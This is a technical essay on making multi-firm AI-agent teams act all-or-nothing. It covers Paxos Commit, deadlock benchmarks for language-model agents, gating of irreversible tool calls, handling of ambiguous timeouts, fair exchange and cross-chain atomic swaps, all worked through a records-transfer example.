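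With three participants and three acceptors, Paxos Commit takes 12 messages, while two-phase commit takes eight. A faster version of Paxos Commit takes 14 but needs no more message delays than two-phase commit. With a single acceptor, Paxos Commit is essentially two-phase commit. The extra messages would add almost no overhead for a team of AI agents.

Suppose each machine is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. Three acceptors lose their majority when at least two are unreachable, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

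| Machines that keep the record | Share of time without a majority | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.7 days |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5 minutes |

If all three machines depend on one cloud provider that is down 0.1% of the time, the total downtime for the group of three more than quadruples, to about 0.13%. To avoid this shared dependency, the company, the old host and a neutral firm could each run one acceptor on separate equipment.

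But the company would lose the coordinator's right to back out at the last moment. A Paxos Commit leader can't overrule a participant's yes vote, and can abort only on behalf of a participant whose vote is missing. If the company wants its own vote, it has to use the payment agent's.

### What more machines cannot cure

Extra acceptors protect the decision, but they do not help a participant that cannot reach any of them. If the deletion agent votes yes and then loses its connection, the other two agents can learn the decision and act on it while the deletion agent still does not know what was decided. Gray and Lamport guarantee a decision only to participants in the working part of the network.

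This is the more common problem. If each of the three agents is unreachable 1% of the time, the chance that at least one misses the announcement is about 3%, a hundred times the chance that three acceptors cannot form a majority. Adding acceptors does not change the chance of a missed announcement.

The next step is to copy the participants too. According to *Consus* (2016), Google's database Spanner runs ordinary two-phase commit but uses Paxos to copy each participant across several machines. If one machine fails, another with the same record takes over. The old host could copy the program that stores the deletion agent's vote and carries out the erasure in the same way. But copies don't help if the old host's whole network goes down, or if the final step needs the approval of a manager who is on holiday.

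Paxos Commit does not ensure that an agent that votes yes will keep its promise, because it covers only crash failures. A final yes in its record shows only that the agent voted yes.

### How well the premises fit teams of agents

The theorem about an eventual attack depends on permanent loss of messages, which is unlikely between firms that do business together. If the software connection fails, somebody at the company can telephone the old host. But temporary partitions do happen, and a phone call during one is a form of waiting.

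The premise that protocols are deterministic doesn't have to hold. A team that keeps its votes and decisions in ordinary code can use a randomised protocol, whose designers place coin tosses at particular steps so that they can prove it will finish. The randomness in a language model's answers is no substitute for these coin tosses.

Asynchrony is the premise that matters most, and *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (Borrill, 2026) argues for rejecting it. A cable between two machines has a known length and speed, and therefore a known maximum delay. In Borrill's view, networks behave asynchronously only because Ethernet, the usual standard for local networks, sends data without confirming that it arrived, a practice left over from when many machines shared one cable. In the proposed replacement, the machines at the two ends of a link exchange the contents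 of small memory registers within a fixed time, after which either both hold the message or neither does. Silence then means that no message was sent.

Borrill is right that the theorem describes a model and is not a law of physics. But the proposal limits only the time messages spend on a link, not the time an agent or its staff take to reply. The company could know within a microsecond that a request has reached the deletion agent's machine and still not know whether the agent will answer today.

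The claim that both ends of a link always match is also too strong. Borrill concedes that a cut cable still partitions the network, and a cable that breaks during an exchange can lose the last message. The Two Generals argument then applies to the two ends.

Van Glabbeek and colleagues study a customer, Alice, who pays Bob through intermediaries because the two have no bank in common. Each bank holds the money in escrow and either passes it on or returns it. Their protocol finishes within a fixed time if there is a known limit on message delays and on how far the clocks drift apart. They prove that without such limits no protocol can guarantee to finish within a fixed time, even if participants fail only by crashing. They also give a protocol that needs only partial synchrony and finishes eventually. A company that promises its customers a move by Friday should therefore check whether its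 partners have agreed to time limits they can keep. If they have not, it can promise only that the move will eventually either happen or be called off.

### Deadlock among language-model agents

Agents can also get stuck when no machine has failed and no message is missing. In a deadlock, each member of a group holds something another member needs, and none lets go. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the standard example, Dijkstra's dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat.

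Copies of one language model played all five philosophers, and at each turn a philosopher could take a fork, put its forks down or wait. When all five moved at the same time and could not talk, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that chose their moves at random deadlocked in only 13% of games. Copies of one model deadlock because they tend to reason alike and reach for the fork on the same side.

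Changes to the rules helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than a chance to exchange messages once:

| Condition for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Games with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| No messages, with instructions on which fork to take first | 0% |
| No messages, with instructions to vary when to reach for a fork | 0% |
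| No messages, ten philosophers | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, so small differences mean little, and the models are no longer the latest. The measure also counts a game as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even though a player could still put one down. It includes games that ran out of time as well. When the philosophers moved one after another, Claude Opus 4.5 still "deadlocked" in 60% of games, although no circle of philosophers was waiting for one another's forks. This was mostly because the model chose to wait too often, in about 36% of its moves.

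In both deadlock and blocking, agents appear to wait forever, but the remedies differ. A deadlocked philosopher can put down a fork at any time without breaking a promise, so a time limit is a safe remedy. A participant in doubt can't safely give up after a time limit, because it has voted yes and only others know whether the team has already committed based on that vote.

Both can occur in the same job. Suppose two companies are each moving records between the same two hosts, and each host can reserve capacity for only one move at a time. If each company reserves capacity at a different host first, neither can get its second reservation. Neither has all its yes votes yet, so either can release what it holds and try again. Requiring everyone to reserve capacity at the hosts in the same order would prevent the deadlock, but it would not help an agent that has voted yes and lost contact with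 its coordinator.

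## Partial execution after the decision

Suppose every agent votes yes and the coordinator has stored its commit record. The team has decided, but no money has moved, the old copy is intact and the customers have not been notified. These three actions still require calls to three different systems. If the first call succeeds and the second fails permanently, the team will have carried out only part of what it unanimously agreed to do.

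### Why software above the tools cannot prevent it

Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their system, Atomix, which holds back an agent's irreversible calls until the decision to commit. If a job contains two or more such calls, Atomix releases them one after another, and a lasting failure after the first leaves the job partly done. They argue that no software placed above the tools can avoid this, because it can only send requests and read replies and so cannot make one firm's action depend on another's. The tools themselves would have to offer a way to prepare an action and later confirm or cancel it, as in two-phase commit or Try-Confirm/Cancel. Ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems do not offer this.

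The argument also depends on the possibility that a later call fails permanently, so it does not apply if every step after the pivot can be retried until it succeeds.

The argument applies fully to the original records move, because the fee, the erasure and the email are all plain calls that may fail. The revised plan's card hold, scheduled erasure and queued email reduce the risk but do not remove it, because the erasure or the email can still fail after the new host has collected the fee. If each had a 1% chance of failing permanently, about 2% of the moves that got past the payment would end partly done, however carefully the agents had voted.

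When a release keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of attempts, releases nothing further, and records which actions it released and which it did not. Stopping is right if the erasure fails, because the email would then be false. But Atomix releases held calls in the order the agent made them, which may not be the safe order. If an agent asked for the email before the payment, the email would go out first.

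### How Atomix and Cordon hold actions back

Atomix wraps each tool in a small piece of code called an adapter. A job then goes through these steps:

1. When the agent calls a tool, the adapter notes what the call reads and changes, and whether somebody can reverse it.
2. A reversible call runs at once, and the adapter keeps instructions for undoing it. An irreversible call stops at the gate. The agent receives a message that the call is in a queue, and carries on.
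3. When no calls are still running, the program in charge of the agent seals the job. Any later addition makes Atomix abort it.
4. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same files, bookings or accounts has finished. If that work changed something the agent had relied on, Atomix aborts the job and tries again.
5. A check supplied by the user can examine the whole job and veto it.
6. If nothing stands in the way, Atomix releases the held calls. Otherwise it discards them and compensates for the reversible ones, starting with the latest.

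A refusal could take effect at step 5, where the company could install a check that blocks the release until every agent's yes is on record. Atomix itself does not judge a job's content. In 22 trials with invalid jobs, it committed all 22 without such a check and none with one.

Cordon is designed to detect harm that appears only when several calls are combined. For example, an agent investigating a system failure might read logs that contain a secret access key, summarise them and post the summary to a chat channel. Each call is routine, but together they may leak the key. Cordon therefore records which earlier results each later step used.

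Cordon writes the agent's file changes to a private version that only the agent can see. It holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox, where each entry lists the recipient, the content, the results it draws on, the permission for it and a number for spotting duplicates. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the owner's policy. If the task passes, Cordon writes a manifest of every pending change, then puts the files in place and releases the messages.

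The manifest and the other records tell Cordon what to do after a crash:

| How far the task had got | What Cordon does after the restart |
|---|---|
| It was ready, but no command had run. | Aborts it |
| Some commands had run. | Asks a person, because it cannot tell how far they got |
| The final check was under way. | Repeats the check |
| The manifest was complete. | Finishes the job if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls it back |
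| A message had gone out. | Sends it again only with evidence that the first attempt did not complete |

### What the tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on a job that included an irreversible email. They made the job abort 100 times for each of five reasons: a tool failed, the agent dropped one of several plans it was trying in parallel, the agent's information went out of date, a check blocked the job before commit, or a call timed out. Any email sent in these 500 trials counted as a leak.

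| Method | Leaks in 500 aborted jobs |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

In another 500 trials where the email should have gone out, every method sent it. Two older methods also leaked nothing, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

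Of the five causes, a veto is the closest to a refusal, and the gate showed no advantage over compensation in that case. Compensation used alone leaked nothing after a veto, probably because the check ran before the email went out. All 400 of its leaks came from the other four causes. The result for the misclassified email is more worrying for a team, because even people who know a classification scheme well often disagree about how to classify an action.

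A second test used simulated customer service for a shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%) and restarting from a checkpoint completed 16 (53%). The other six methods completed between 0 and 7%. Atomix had completed 60% of a smaller set of ten tasks without any faults, so the faults barely lowered its completion rate. Restarting finishes about as many tasks as Atomix, but it can repeat an email or payment that has already gone through.

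*Cordon* reports a test on 45 risky workflows, made by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm took effect. The existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, but deleted far more files than the policy permitted. The test used each defence alone, so it doesn't show how well several would work together. The researchers also built the workflows around the kind of risk Cordon checks for, so the perfect score shows that the design works as intended, but not how often it would help in ordinary work.

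Cordon did not measurably lower scores on two sets of harmless tasks. On one set, the score was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on the other it was 100% in both cases. When the user approved every flagged action in the risky workflows, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

These results are weak evidence for teams from several firms. Atomix runs as one process, and its researchers injected faults at rates chosen to strain the system. Cordon's tests concern violations of one owner's policy. Neither system was tested with a separately owned participant that voted yes and then declined. If the old host's software rejects the call to erase, a gate at the company can do nothing more.

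### When nobody knows whether an action took effect

When a release fails, the team at least knows the outcome. Often, though, the coordinator gets no reply to a request before its time limit and can't tell whether the action happened. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that asking the service may not resolve this, because a reply of "no" can be accurate at that moment while the original request is still on its way.

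*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) presents Limbo, a test that puts agents in this position. The agent sees exactly the same timeout in each of the following cases, although the right responses differ:

| What happened to the request | Right response |
|---|---|
| The service never carried it out. | Check, then send it again. |
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost. | Check, then leave it alone. |
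| The service will carry it out 90 seconds after the agent sent it. | Send it again with the same key, or wait and call in a person. |
| The service will carry it out after anything from 40 seconds to two hours. | Send it again with the same key. |

A request's key is the number that lets a service recognise a repeated request as a duplicate. *RetryBench* (2026), summarising Limbo's results, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused a duplicate in 65% of the late cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. The duplicates came from requests where the agent had left out or changed the key. None of the 432 repeated requests with the original key caused a duplicate. This is another reason to have ordinary software store the finished call, including its key, instead of letting the model write it again.

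Without such a key, the coordinator has a harder choice. It can look for more evidence, wait, work on other parts of the job, compensate or call in a person. Zhu and colleagues built a controller that keeps a list of every state consistent with what it has observed. It rules out any action that would do new harm in any of these states, however unlikely. It reports the job complete only if the job is complete in all of them and will remain so after all pending requests have taken effect.

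The researchers tried five ways of choosing among the permitted actions on 37 simulated cases. Planning several steps ahead, looking only one step ahead, and two sets of fixed rules each completed 28 cases. Stopping immediately completed two. Planning incurred slightly lower simulated fees than one of the sets of rules (188 units against 192), but took 9.5 seconds of computing time instead of 0.14. In most of the remaining nine cases, the controller handed the job to a person. In one case the action had taken effect, but the controller could not confirm this from anything it could observe.

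Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, attempted 29 cases each and did much worse without the planner's recommendations. Given only the evidence, they completed 9 of 58 runs and proposed 317 unsafe actions, which the controller blocked. When the planner also recommended the next action, they completed 30 runs and proposed 123 unsafe actions. Since simple rules matched the planner in the first experiment, advice from such rules might have helped just as much, but the researchers did not test this. The controller also knew in advance every way each simulated service could behave, which no real coordinator does.

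In the records move, each step needs its own treatment. The old host can safely repeat the erasure as long as nobody has stored anything new in the same place. A second email would annoy customers but do little harm. The fee is harder to handle. If the new host's attempt to collect it times out and the card processor shows no charge, the coordinator might conclude that the charge failed and call off the move, but the charge may still go through a minute later. The coordinator should first ask the processor to cancel the hold, and abort only when the processor confirms that no later charge against the hold can succeed. Only the service itself can block a late request, so if it offers no way to do that, the coordinator has to wait or ask a person to decide.

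### When a blocked participant decides alone

Participants in doubt can also do damage if they stop waiting for the decision. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991) defines XA, a standard that lets databases from different makers take part in the same two-phase commit. XA allows for databases that vote yes and then commit or roll back without waiting for the coordinator, which it calls making a heuristic decision.

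This escape exists because some applications cannot tolerate indefinite blocking, according to Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes*. Progress's documentation for the MarkLogic database says an administrator may force the decision when a server has lost contact with its coordinator for a long time, but advises this only as a last resort because it can damage the data.

XA requires a participant that decides alone to keep a record of what it did and to report it when the coordinator returns, even if it guessed correctly. It may delete the record only with the coordinator's permission. The coordinator therefore learns of a wrong guess only after the participant has acted on it. The participant reports one of four codes, which mean that it committed, that it rolled back, that it did some of each, or that it may have decided alone but the outcome is uncertain. According to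 Red Hat, people usually have to repair the result by hand, because automatic repair would require knowledge of what the data mean.

Suppose the deletion agent has voted yes and lost contact with the coordinator, and can't wait any longer because the old host needs the storage space.

| The team's decision | If the agent keeps the copy | If the agent erases the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The old host still has data it should have erased. | The guess is right. |
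| Abort | The guess is right. | The records are lost once the new host wipes its unpaid copy. |

Erasing the copy by mistake is far worse than keeping it by mistake. The firms should therefore agree before the vote that an agent that can no longer wait will keep the copy, even if it thinks a commit is more likely. Similarly, the payment agent should leave the fee unpaid when in doubt, as long as the copy is not erased until payment is confirmed.

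An expiring card hold has much the same effect as a heuristic rollback, except that the coordinator knows the expiry date in advance. Red Hat notes that the timing of a database's heuristic decision, and whether it is to commit or roll back, depend on the software. A team that allows such decisions should set both the timing and the outcome in advance.

### When part is better than nothing

All-or-nothing action takes extra time and means discarding work, so a team should insist on it only when stopping halfway would leave things worse than never starting. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Robert Escriva argues that stopping halfway would not do so in a product of the database company Chroma, in which a swarm of agents builds a shared wiki. Each agent takes a batch of company data, searches for relevant pages, then reads and updates them, which may take several minutes.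 When two database jobs conflict, the system can abort one and rerun the same code in milliseconds. An aborted agent would have to repeat its search and reasoning, which would take minutes and use more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

Chroma's Fission protocol therefore keeps the finished part of an interrupted job. An agent locks a page when it first reads it. If an agent with an older batch needs that page, the agent holding the lock releases all its locks and starts again later, but its completed edits remain. Each page is still all-or-nothing, so no reader sees a half-written one. Escriva reasons that a useful fact is no less useful because the agent that added it had to stop. That holds when each edit is valuable by itself, but not when an agent moving a section between pages has to stop after deleting it from the first.

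*Agentic Transaction* makes the opposite case for agents that analyse data. Its system works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. Only work that passes the check enters the agent's workspace and memory. On one group of tasks about the environment, the system scored 90.0%. When the researchers let failed steps remain, the score fell to 78.3% because the agent built on its own mistakes. However, the full system used about a third more tokens than the version that kept failed steps.

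The two positions are compatible, because the agents stop for different reasons. In Chroma's wiki, an agent stops because another one needs the same page, which is no reason to doubt the edits it has already finished. In the data analysis, a step fails its check, which is a good reason to distrust its result. A team could therefore keep completed work after a conflict and discard it after a failed check. However, neither source tests irreversible actions in the outside world, since a wiki's owner can correct a bad page and an analyst can delete a bad file.

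None of the six partial outcomes of the records move is acceptable, but much of the harm comes from a single email that makes two claims. The mailing firm could reduce the need for all-or-nothing action by announcing the new host once the fee has been paid and sending a second email once the old host has erased its copy. Both emails would then be true when customers received them.

The company would no longer need a joint decision, but the steps would have to happen in the right order. The old host would erase the data only after payment, and the mailing firm would announce only what had already happened. If the work stopped at any point, the company would have either its old arrangement or a working new one, at worst with a leftover copy at the old host or an announcement still to send. No agent would have to wait in doubt. But the company would pay before the old host had promised to erase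 the data. A company that has told its customers that only one firm will hold their records might reasonably insist on that promise first.

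## Participants who break their promises

The old host's promise to erase the data protects the company only if the host keeps that promise, and neither two-phase commit nor Paxos Commit can ensure that it will. The old host can vote yes, wait until the company has paid the new host, and then refuse to erase the data.

The old host could gain from this even though the fee goes to somebody else, because it would still have a valuable customer database and would be in a stronger bargaining position. Suppose the set-up fee is $10,000 and the old host demands $3,000 for the erasure. Before paying the fee, the company can call off the move at no cost. Afterward, calling it off would waste $10,000, so the company may well agree to the extra $3,000. Having the old host erase first would only shift the problem, because the new host would then hold the only copy and could raise its own price.

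The company could instead offer the old host $2,000 to erase the data. They would make this exchange after the new host has received its fee, so that no records are at risk. But the old host may keep the data if the company pays first, and the company may not pay if the old host erases the data first.

### Why two parties cannot manage it alone

Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, describe two parties who each have an electronic item and a description of the item they want in return. A protocol for the exchange has to meet three conditions:

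- **Effectiveness.** If both parties follow the protocol, both items match their descriptions and neither party wants to withdraw, each ends up with the other's item.
- **Termination.** A party that follows the protocol eventually finishes, with either a success or an abort.
- **Fairness.** If one party cheats or an item does not match its description, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

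A commit protocol only has to collect votes, but a fair exchange also requires somebody to check that each item is what its owner said it was.

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party they both trust. The two send messages back and forth, so one of them, say the buyer, must be the first to receive everything needed to use the other's item. The buyer can then stop sending messages, which leaves the seller without a usable item.

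Besides the lack of a trusted third party, the argument assumes three things. The parties can communicate only by messages. Each item is useful only as a whole, and nobody can take it back after the exchange. The protocol must be certain to end fairly, not just highly likely to.

Known time limits make consensus possible, but they are not enough for fair exchange. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when communication is synchronous, fair exchange has no solution unless there is an identified process that everyone can trust from the start.

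Relaxing the other premises helps more. If the parties can divide their items into small parts of similar value, they can exchange them one piece at a time, so a cheat gains at most one piece. The company could pay $200 for each tenth of its records that the old host erases, but this protects the company only if it can check each erasure. Other protocols reduce the probability of an unfair ending to about 1 in *n* by using roughly *n* rounds of messages. Pagnia and colleagues consider these impractical because they need contracts of a special form or unusual assumptions about the network.

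### A third party that acts only in a dispute

The simplest solution is to give both items to a trusted third party, which checks them and passes them on, like the escrow officer in a house sale. But this party has to take part in every exchange. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol that needs the third party only when something goes wrong.

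Suppose Alice wants to exchange an electronic cheque for Bob's electronic airline ticket. Both are digital signatures, numbers that only the signer can produce but anyone can check.

1. Alice encrypts her signature so that only the third party can open it, and sends it to Bob with evidence that it really contains the cheque.
2. Bob checks the evidence and sends Alice his own signature, encrypted in the same way.
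3. Alice checks Bob's evidence and sends him the cheque itself.
4. Bob sends Alice the ticket.

The evidence comes from a 40-part test. In each part, the recipient chooses at random which of two pieces of information to inspect. A false envelope passes the whole test with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion.

If a message fails to arrive or is wrong, either party can go to the third party, which acts on the first request it receives:

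| First request | What the third party does | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks to abort. | It records that the exchange is off. | It refuses to open either envelope. |
| Bob asks to complete, and hands over his ticket. | It opens Alice's envelope for him and keeps the ticket for her. | If Alice asks to abort, she gets the ticket instead. |
| Alice asks to complete. | It opens Bob's envelope for her. | Alice can no longer abort, and Bob can still get the cheque. |

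This protocol needs no time limits. If the third party is honest and eventually answers, neither party can make the other wait. Asokan and colleagues point out that in earlier protocols, a long time limit left one party waiting too long, while a short one exposed the other to cheating. But if the third party is unreachable, a party with a dispute has to wait, much like a participant that has lost contact with its coordinator.

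The protocol works because the third party can produce a missing signature by opening an envelope. Pagnia and colleagues call an item generatable if the third party can produce it, and revocable if the third party can cancel it after delivery, as with some card payments. If the buyer makes a revocable payment first and the goods never arrive, the third party can cancel the payment.

The old host cannot put an erasure in an envelope, and nobody can cancel one. The company could use the protocol to exchange its $2,000 for a signed certificate of erasure, but the certificate might be false. The certificate would give the company evidence to take to court, which Pagnia and colleagues rank as a weaker form of fairness, partly because lawsuits are expensive and uncertain.

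### An atomic swap, step by step

Software can replace the trusted third party when the items are entries in a digital ledger. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, so no single owner can alter it. People can publish programs on it, called smart contracts, which can hold assets and release them under fixed conditions. The two parties then have to trust the ledger and the program instead of each other.

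*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) gives an example with three ledgers. Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoin. Alice wants the car but has only a different cryptocurrency, and Bob is willing to trade his bitcoin for Alice's coins. Their state government records car titles on a blockchain. Suppose that the car, the bitcoin and Alice's coins are each worth $20,000, and that 12 hours is always enough for one person to act on a ledger and another to notice.

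Alice chooses a secret number and computes its hash, a number that is easy to calculate from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. She publishes only the hash, which all three contracts use as a lock. Each contract releases its asset to the named recipient if that person supplies the secret before the deadline, and otherwise returns the asset to its owner.

| Latest time | Step | Deadline for claiming the asset |
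|---|---|---|
| Hour 12 | Alice locks $20,000 of her coins for Bob. | Hour 72 |
| Hour 24 | Bob locks $20,000 of bitcoin for Carol. | Hour 60 |
| Hour 36 | Carol locks the car's title for Alice. | Hour 48 |
| Hour 48 | Alice supplies the secret and gets the title. Carol can now read the secret. | |
| Hour 60 | Carol supplies the secret and gets the bitcoin. Bob can now read the secret. | |
| Hour 72 | Bob supplies the secret and gets Alice's coins. | |

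If anyone stops during the first three steps, all the locked assets go back to their owners. The order matters because Alice knows the secret from the start. If Carol locked the title before Bob had locked his bitcoin, Alice could take the car and Carol might get nothing. Bob's and Alice's contracts also need different deadlines. If they expired at the same moment, Carol could claim the bitcoin at the last minute and leave Bob no time to claim Alice's coins.

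*Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) describes such a swap as a "hardened" two-phase commit, since ordinary two-phase commit relies on everyone acting in good faith. Locking an asset replaces the yes vote and makes the promise credible, because the owner can no longer spend the asset elsewhere.

The swap still does not guarantee all-or-nothing action. If Carol fails to use the secret by hour 60, Alice has the car, Bob gets his bitcoin back and Carol has lost $20,000. Herlihy's protocol guarantees only that nobody who follows it pays without receiving everything they were due. A participant in two-phase commit that is offline when the decision arrives can carry it out a week later, but a participant in a swap can lose its property by being offline. An AI agent that needs a manager's approval for each step should therefore get it before locking anything.

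Swaps of this kind are used in practice. According to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025), the idea appeared on an internet forum in 2013 and remained mostly theoretical for four years. A swap between two ledgers currently takes at least four transactions.

Herlihy also proves that a swap gives every group of participants a reason to follow the rules only if one can start from any participant and reach every other by following the transfers. The original records move fails this test because the old host gives the company an erasure and receives nothing, so it does better by withholding the erasure. The $2,000 payment to the old host supplies the missing transfer.

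### Walking away at another's expense

A swap protects participants from losing their property, but not from losing the use of it while it is locked up. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) illustrates the problem with a swap between two people. Alice locks her tokens first, for 36 hours, and Bob then locks his until hour 24. Alice claims Bob's tokens with her secret, which Bob then uses to claim her tokens.

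Suppose both sets of tokens are worth $10,000 at the start, and Alice's fall to $9,000 after she has locked them. Bob would now be giving up $10,000 for $9,000, so he saves $1,000 by walking away, and he pays no penalty. Alice cannot sell her tokens until hour 36, even if their price keeps falling.

If Bob does lock his tokens, the choice passes to Alice. She can watch the price and withhold her secret if Bob's tokens lose value, in which case his tokens stay locked for another 12 hours or so. In finance, a right to trade at a fixed price without an obligation to do so is called an option, and buyers pay for it, but here both sides get one free. Each has a reason to act as slowly as the deadlines allow, because a longer wait gives prices more time to move.

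Similarly, once the payment agent has placed its card hold in the records move, the old host can delay its vote while it tries to win the company back with a new offer. Meanwhile the company can't use the held money, and the new host has to store a copy it may soon wipe. Xue and Herlihy expect the problem wherever one party can trick another into tying up a resource, such as storage or network capacity.

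### Deposits against walking away

One remedy for broken promises in a swap is for both sides to put down deposits before they lock anything valuable. They get the deposits back if the swap succeeds. If one side backs out, its deposit compensates the other.

It is harder to set this up than it sounds, because a contract on one blockchain has no direct access to another. Bob's deposit sits on the ledger with Alice's tokens, and the contract there pays it to Alice if Bob fails to claim them. But Bob may have failed to claim them only because Alice never revealed the secret. To correct for this, Alice has to deposit enough to cover both her own penalty and Bob's. If each penalty is $100, Alice deposits $200 and Bob deposits $100:

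| What happens | Alice's gain or loss | Bob's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both complete the swap. | $0 | $0 |
| Alice locks her tokens and Bob walks away. | +$100 | −$100 |
| Both lock their tokens and Alice walks away. | −$100 | +$100 |

In the last case, Bob receives Alice's $200 and loses his own $100.

The deposits create a smaller version of the same problem, since one side can put down a deposit before the other leaves. Xue and Herlihy reduce this risk by protecting large deposits with smaller ones. Suppose each side is swapping $1,000,000 and accepts 1% as compensation for a lock-up. By their formula, the larger deposit in the last round is $20,000. A $300 deposit protects that one, and a $4 deposit protects the $300. Three rounds therefore reduce the unprotected amount to $4, but it cannot reach zero because somebody always has to put down the first deposit.

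Groups need larger deposits. If everyone in a group trades with everyone else, the largest deposit grows exponentially with the number of members, but extra rounds of small deposits can reduce this to steady growth.

A deposit can also punish an honest refusal. In an example from Xue and Herlihy, Alice auctions tickets and tries to take Bob's money without giving him the tickets. Bob protects himself by withholding his final vote, but a simple deposit scheme would then make him pay the others. Xue and Herlihy solve this by requiring a deposit only from Alice, since the bidders cannot lock up anyone else's property.

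The records move has no such easy solution. If the deletion agent voted yes and then learned of a court order to preserve the data, it would have to refuse, and the old host would lose its deposit just as if it had held out for money. The firms could make an exception for court orders, but somebody they all trust would have to judge whether the exception applied.

### A weaker goal than all-or-nothing

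Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019), in *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce*, argue that no protocol can enforce all-or-nothing action when participants may do anything. They replace it with three properties:

1. Everyone who follows the rules ends up with an acceptable result.
2. Nobody who follows the rules has property locked up forever.
3. If everyone follows the rules and is willing to accept the deal, all the transfers happen.

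Every participant accepts a result in which all the transfers happen or none do, and may also accept other results. Herlihy and colleagues make no assumption about how many participants break the rules or why. An agent infected with a computer virus and an agent that lies for profit both count as deviating.

In one example, Alice brokers a trade between Bob and Carol, who hold different currencies. Each is to give Alice 101 coins and receive 100 of the other kind. To save time, Alice pays both of them from her own reserves. A virus then makes her stop communicating with Bob, so his coins return to him when the time limit expires, while Carol's trade goes through. The deal has aborted for Bob and committed for Carol, but neither is worse off than before. Alice, who broke the rules, bears the loss.

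One of the two proposed protocols uses time limits and needs a known bound on delays. Each participant's yes vote has to reach the contracts that hold the assets. Participants can forward one another's votes, and each signature added along the way extends the deadline for that vote. Without the extension, a participant could vote on one ledger at the last moment and leave the others no time to copy the vote to the next.

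The other protocol tolerates long delays but needs a single ledger where all participants record their votes. The deal commits if every participant's yes appears there before anyone's no. A participant that has voted yes can therefore still withdraw while another yes is missing, although the rules require it to give the others a reasonable time to vote first. Two-phase commit does not let a participant withdraw after voting yes. Under this protocol, a participant is stuck waiting only if the shared ledger cannot be reached.

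The weaker goal suits trades in which each participant can judge the result by what it gave and received, but it suits the records move poorly. Herlihy and colleagues assume that a participant is always content to receive more or pay less than it expected. But if the company received its erasure without having paid the new host, it would lose its records. The three properties also protect only the participants, so a result can count as acceptable even if it harms customers who receive a false email.

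### Payments through intermediaries

In the payment protocols of van Glabbeek and colleagues, Alice pays Bob through intermediaries. Bob signs a certificate that Alice's debt is settled, and the certificate travels back to her as the money travels to him. Each bank promises to release the money to the next person in the chain if the certificate arrives in time.

In their protocol with fixed time limits, banks further from Bob need longer limits. Suppose every message takes at most a minute, every participant reacts within an hour, and the clocks agree. By their formulas, the bank nearest Bob has to keep its promise open for an hour and two minutes, and each bank further back adds four hours and four minutes. With three intermediaries and four banks, Alice's bank has to keep its promise open for more than 13 hours. Almost all of that time is for reactions, so faster networks would hardly help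 a chain of slow AI agents.

Van Glabbeek and colleagues prove that if message delays have no known limit, then even without a deadline, no protocol can keep everyone's money safe, let everyone finish eventually, and guarantee that Bob is paid whenever all participants follow the rules. The last person to hold the certificate before Alice cannot have been paid for it yet, because someone who already had the money could keep the certificate too. If the holder goes silent, the others must eventually finish without the certificate, and Alice gets her money back. If the holder does send the certificate but the message is very slow, the others see the same thing and finish in the same way, so an honest holder goes unpaid.

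The proposed solution is a transaction manager, which issues a commit certificate or an abort certificate, but never both. Anyone who grows impatient can ask it to abort, so Bob is sure to be paid only if everyone follows the rules and waits long enough. The manager can be a single trusted firm or a group of validators that decide together. A group works if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, even if the faulty ones lie. A valid certificate needs more signatures than there can be faulty validators, so at least one honest validator must have signed it.

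### What carries over to AI agents

These methods work best for money and for other assets that exist only as entries in a ledger. Herlihy's theorem about who has a reason to cheat assumes that every transfer appears on a blockchain. As he points out, it would fail if Carol had a drone drop the Cadillac in Alice's driveway without recording the transfer. The steps of the records move differ in how far a neutral firm could guarantee them:

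| Step | Can a neutral firm hold it in advance? | Can a neutral firm carry it out? | Can a neutral firm reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | Yes, as money in escrow | Yes | Only if the new host or a card issuer agrees |
| Erase the old copy | No | Only if it controls the storage or the only encryption key | No |
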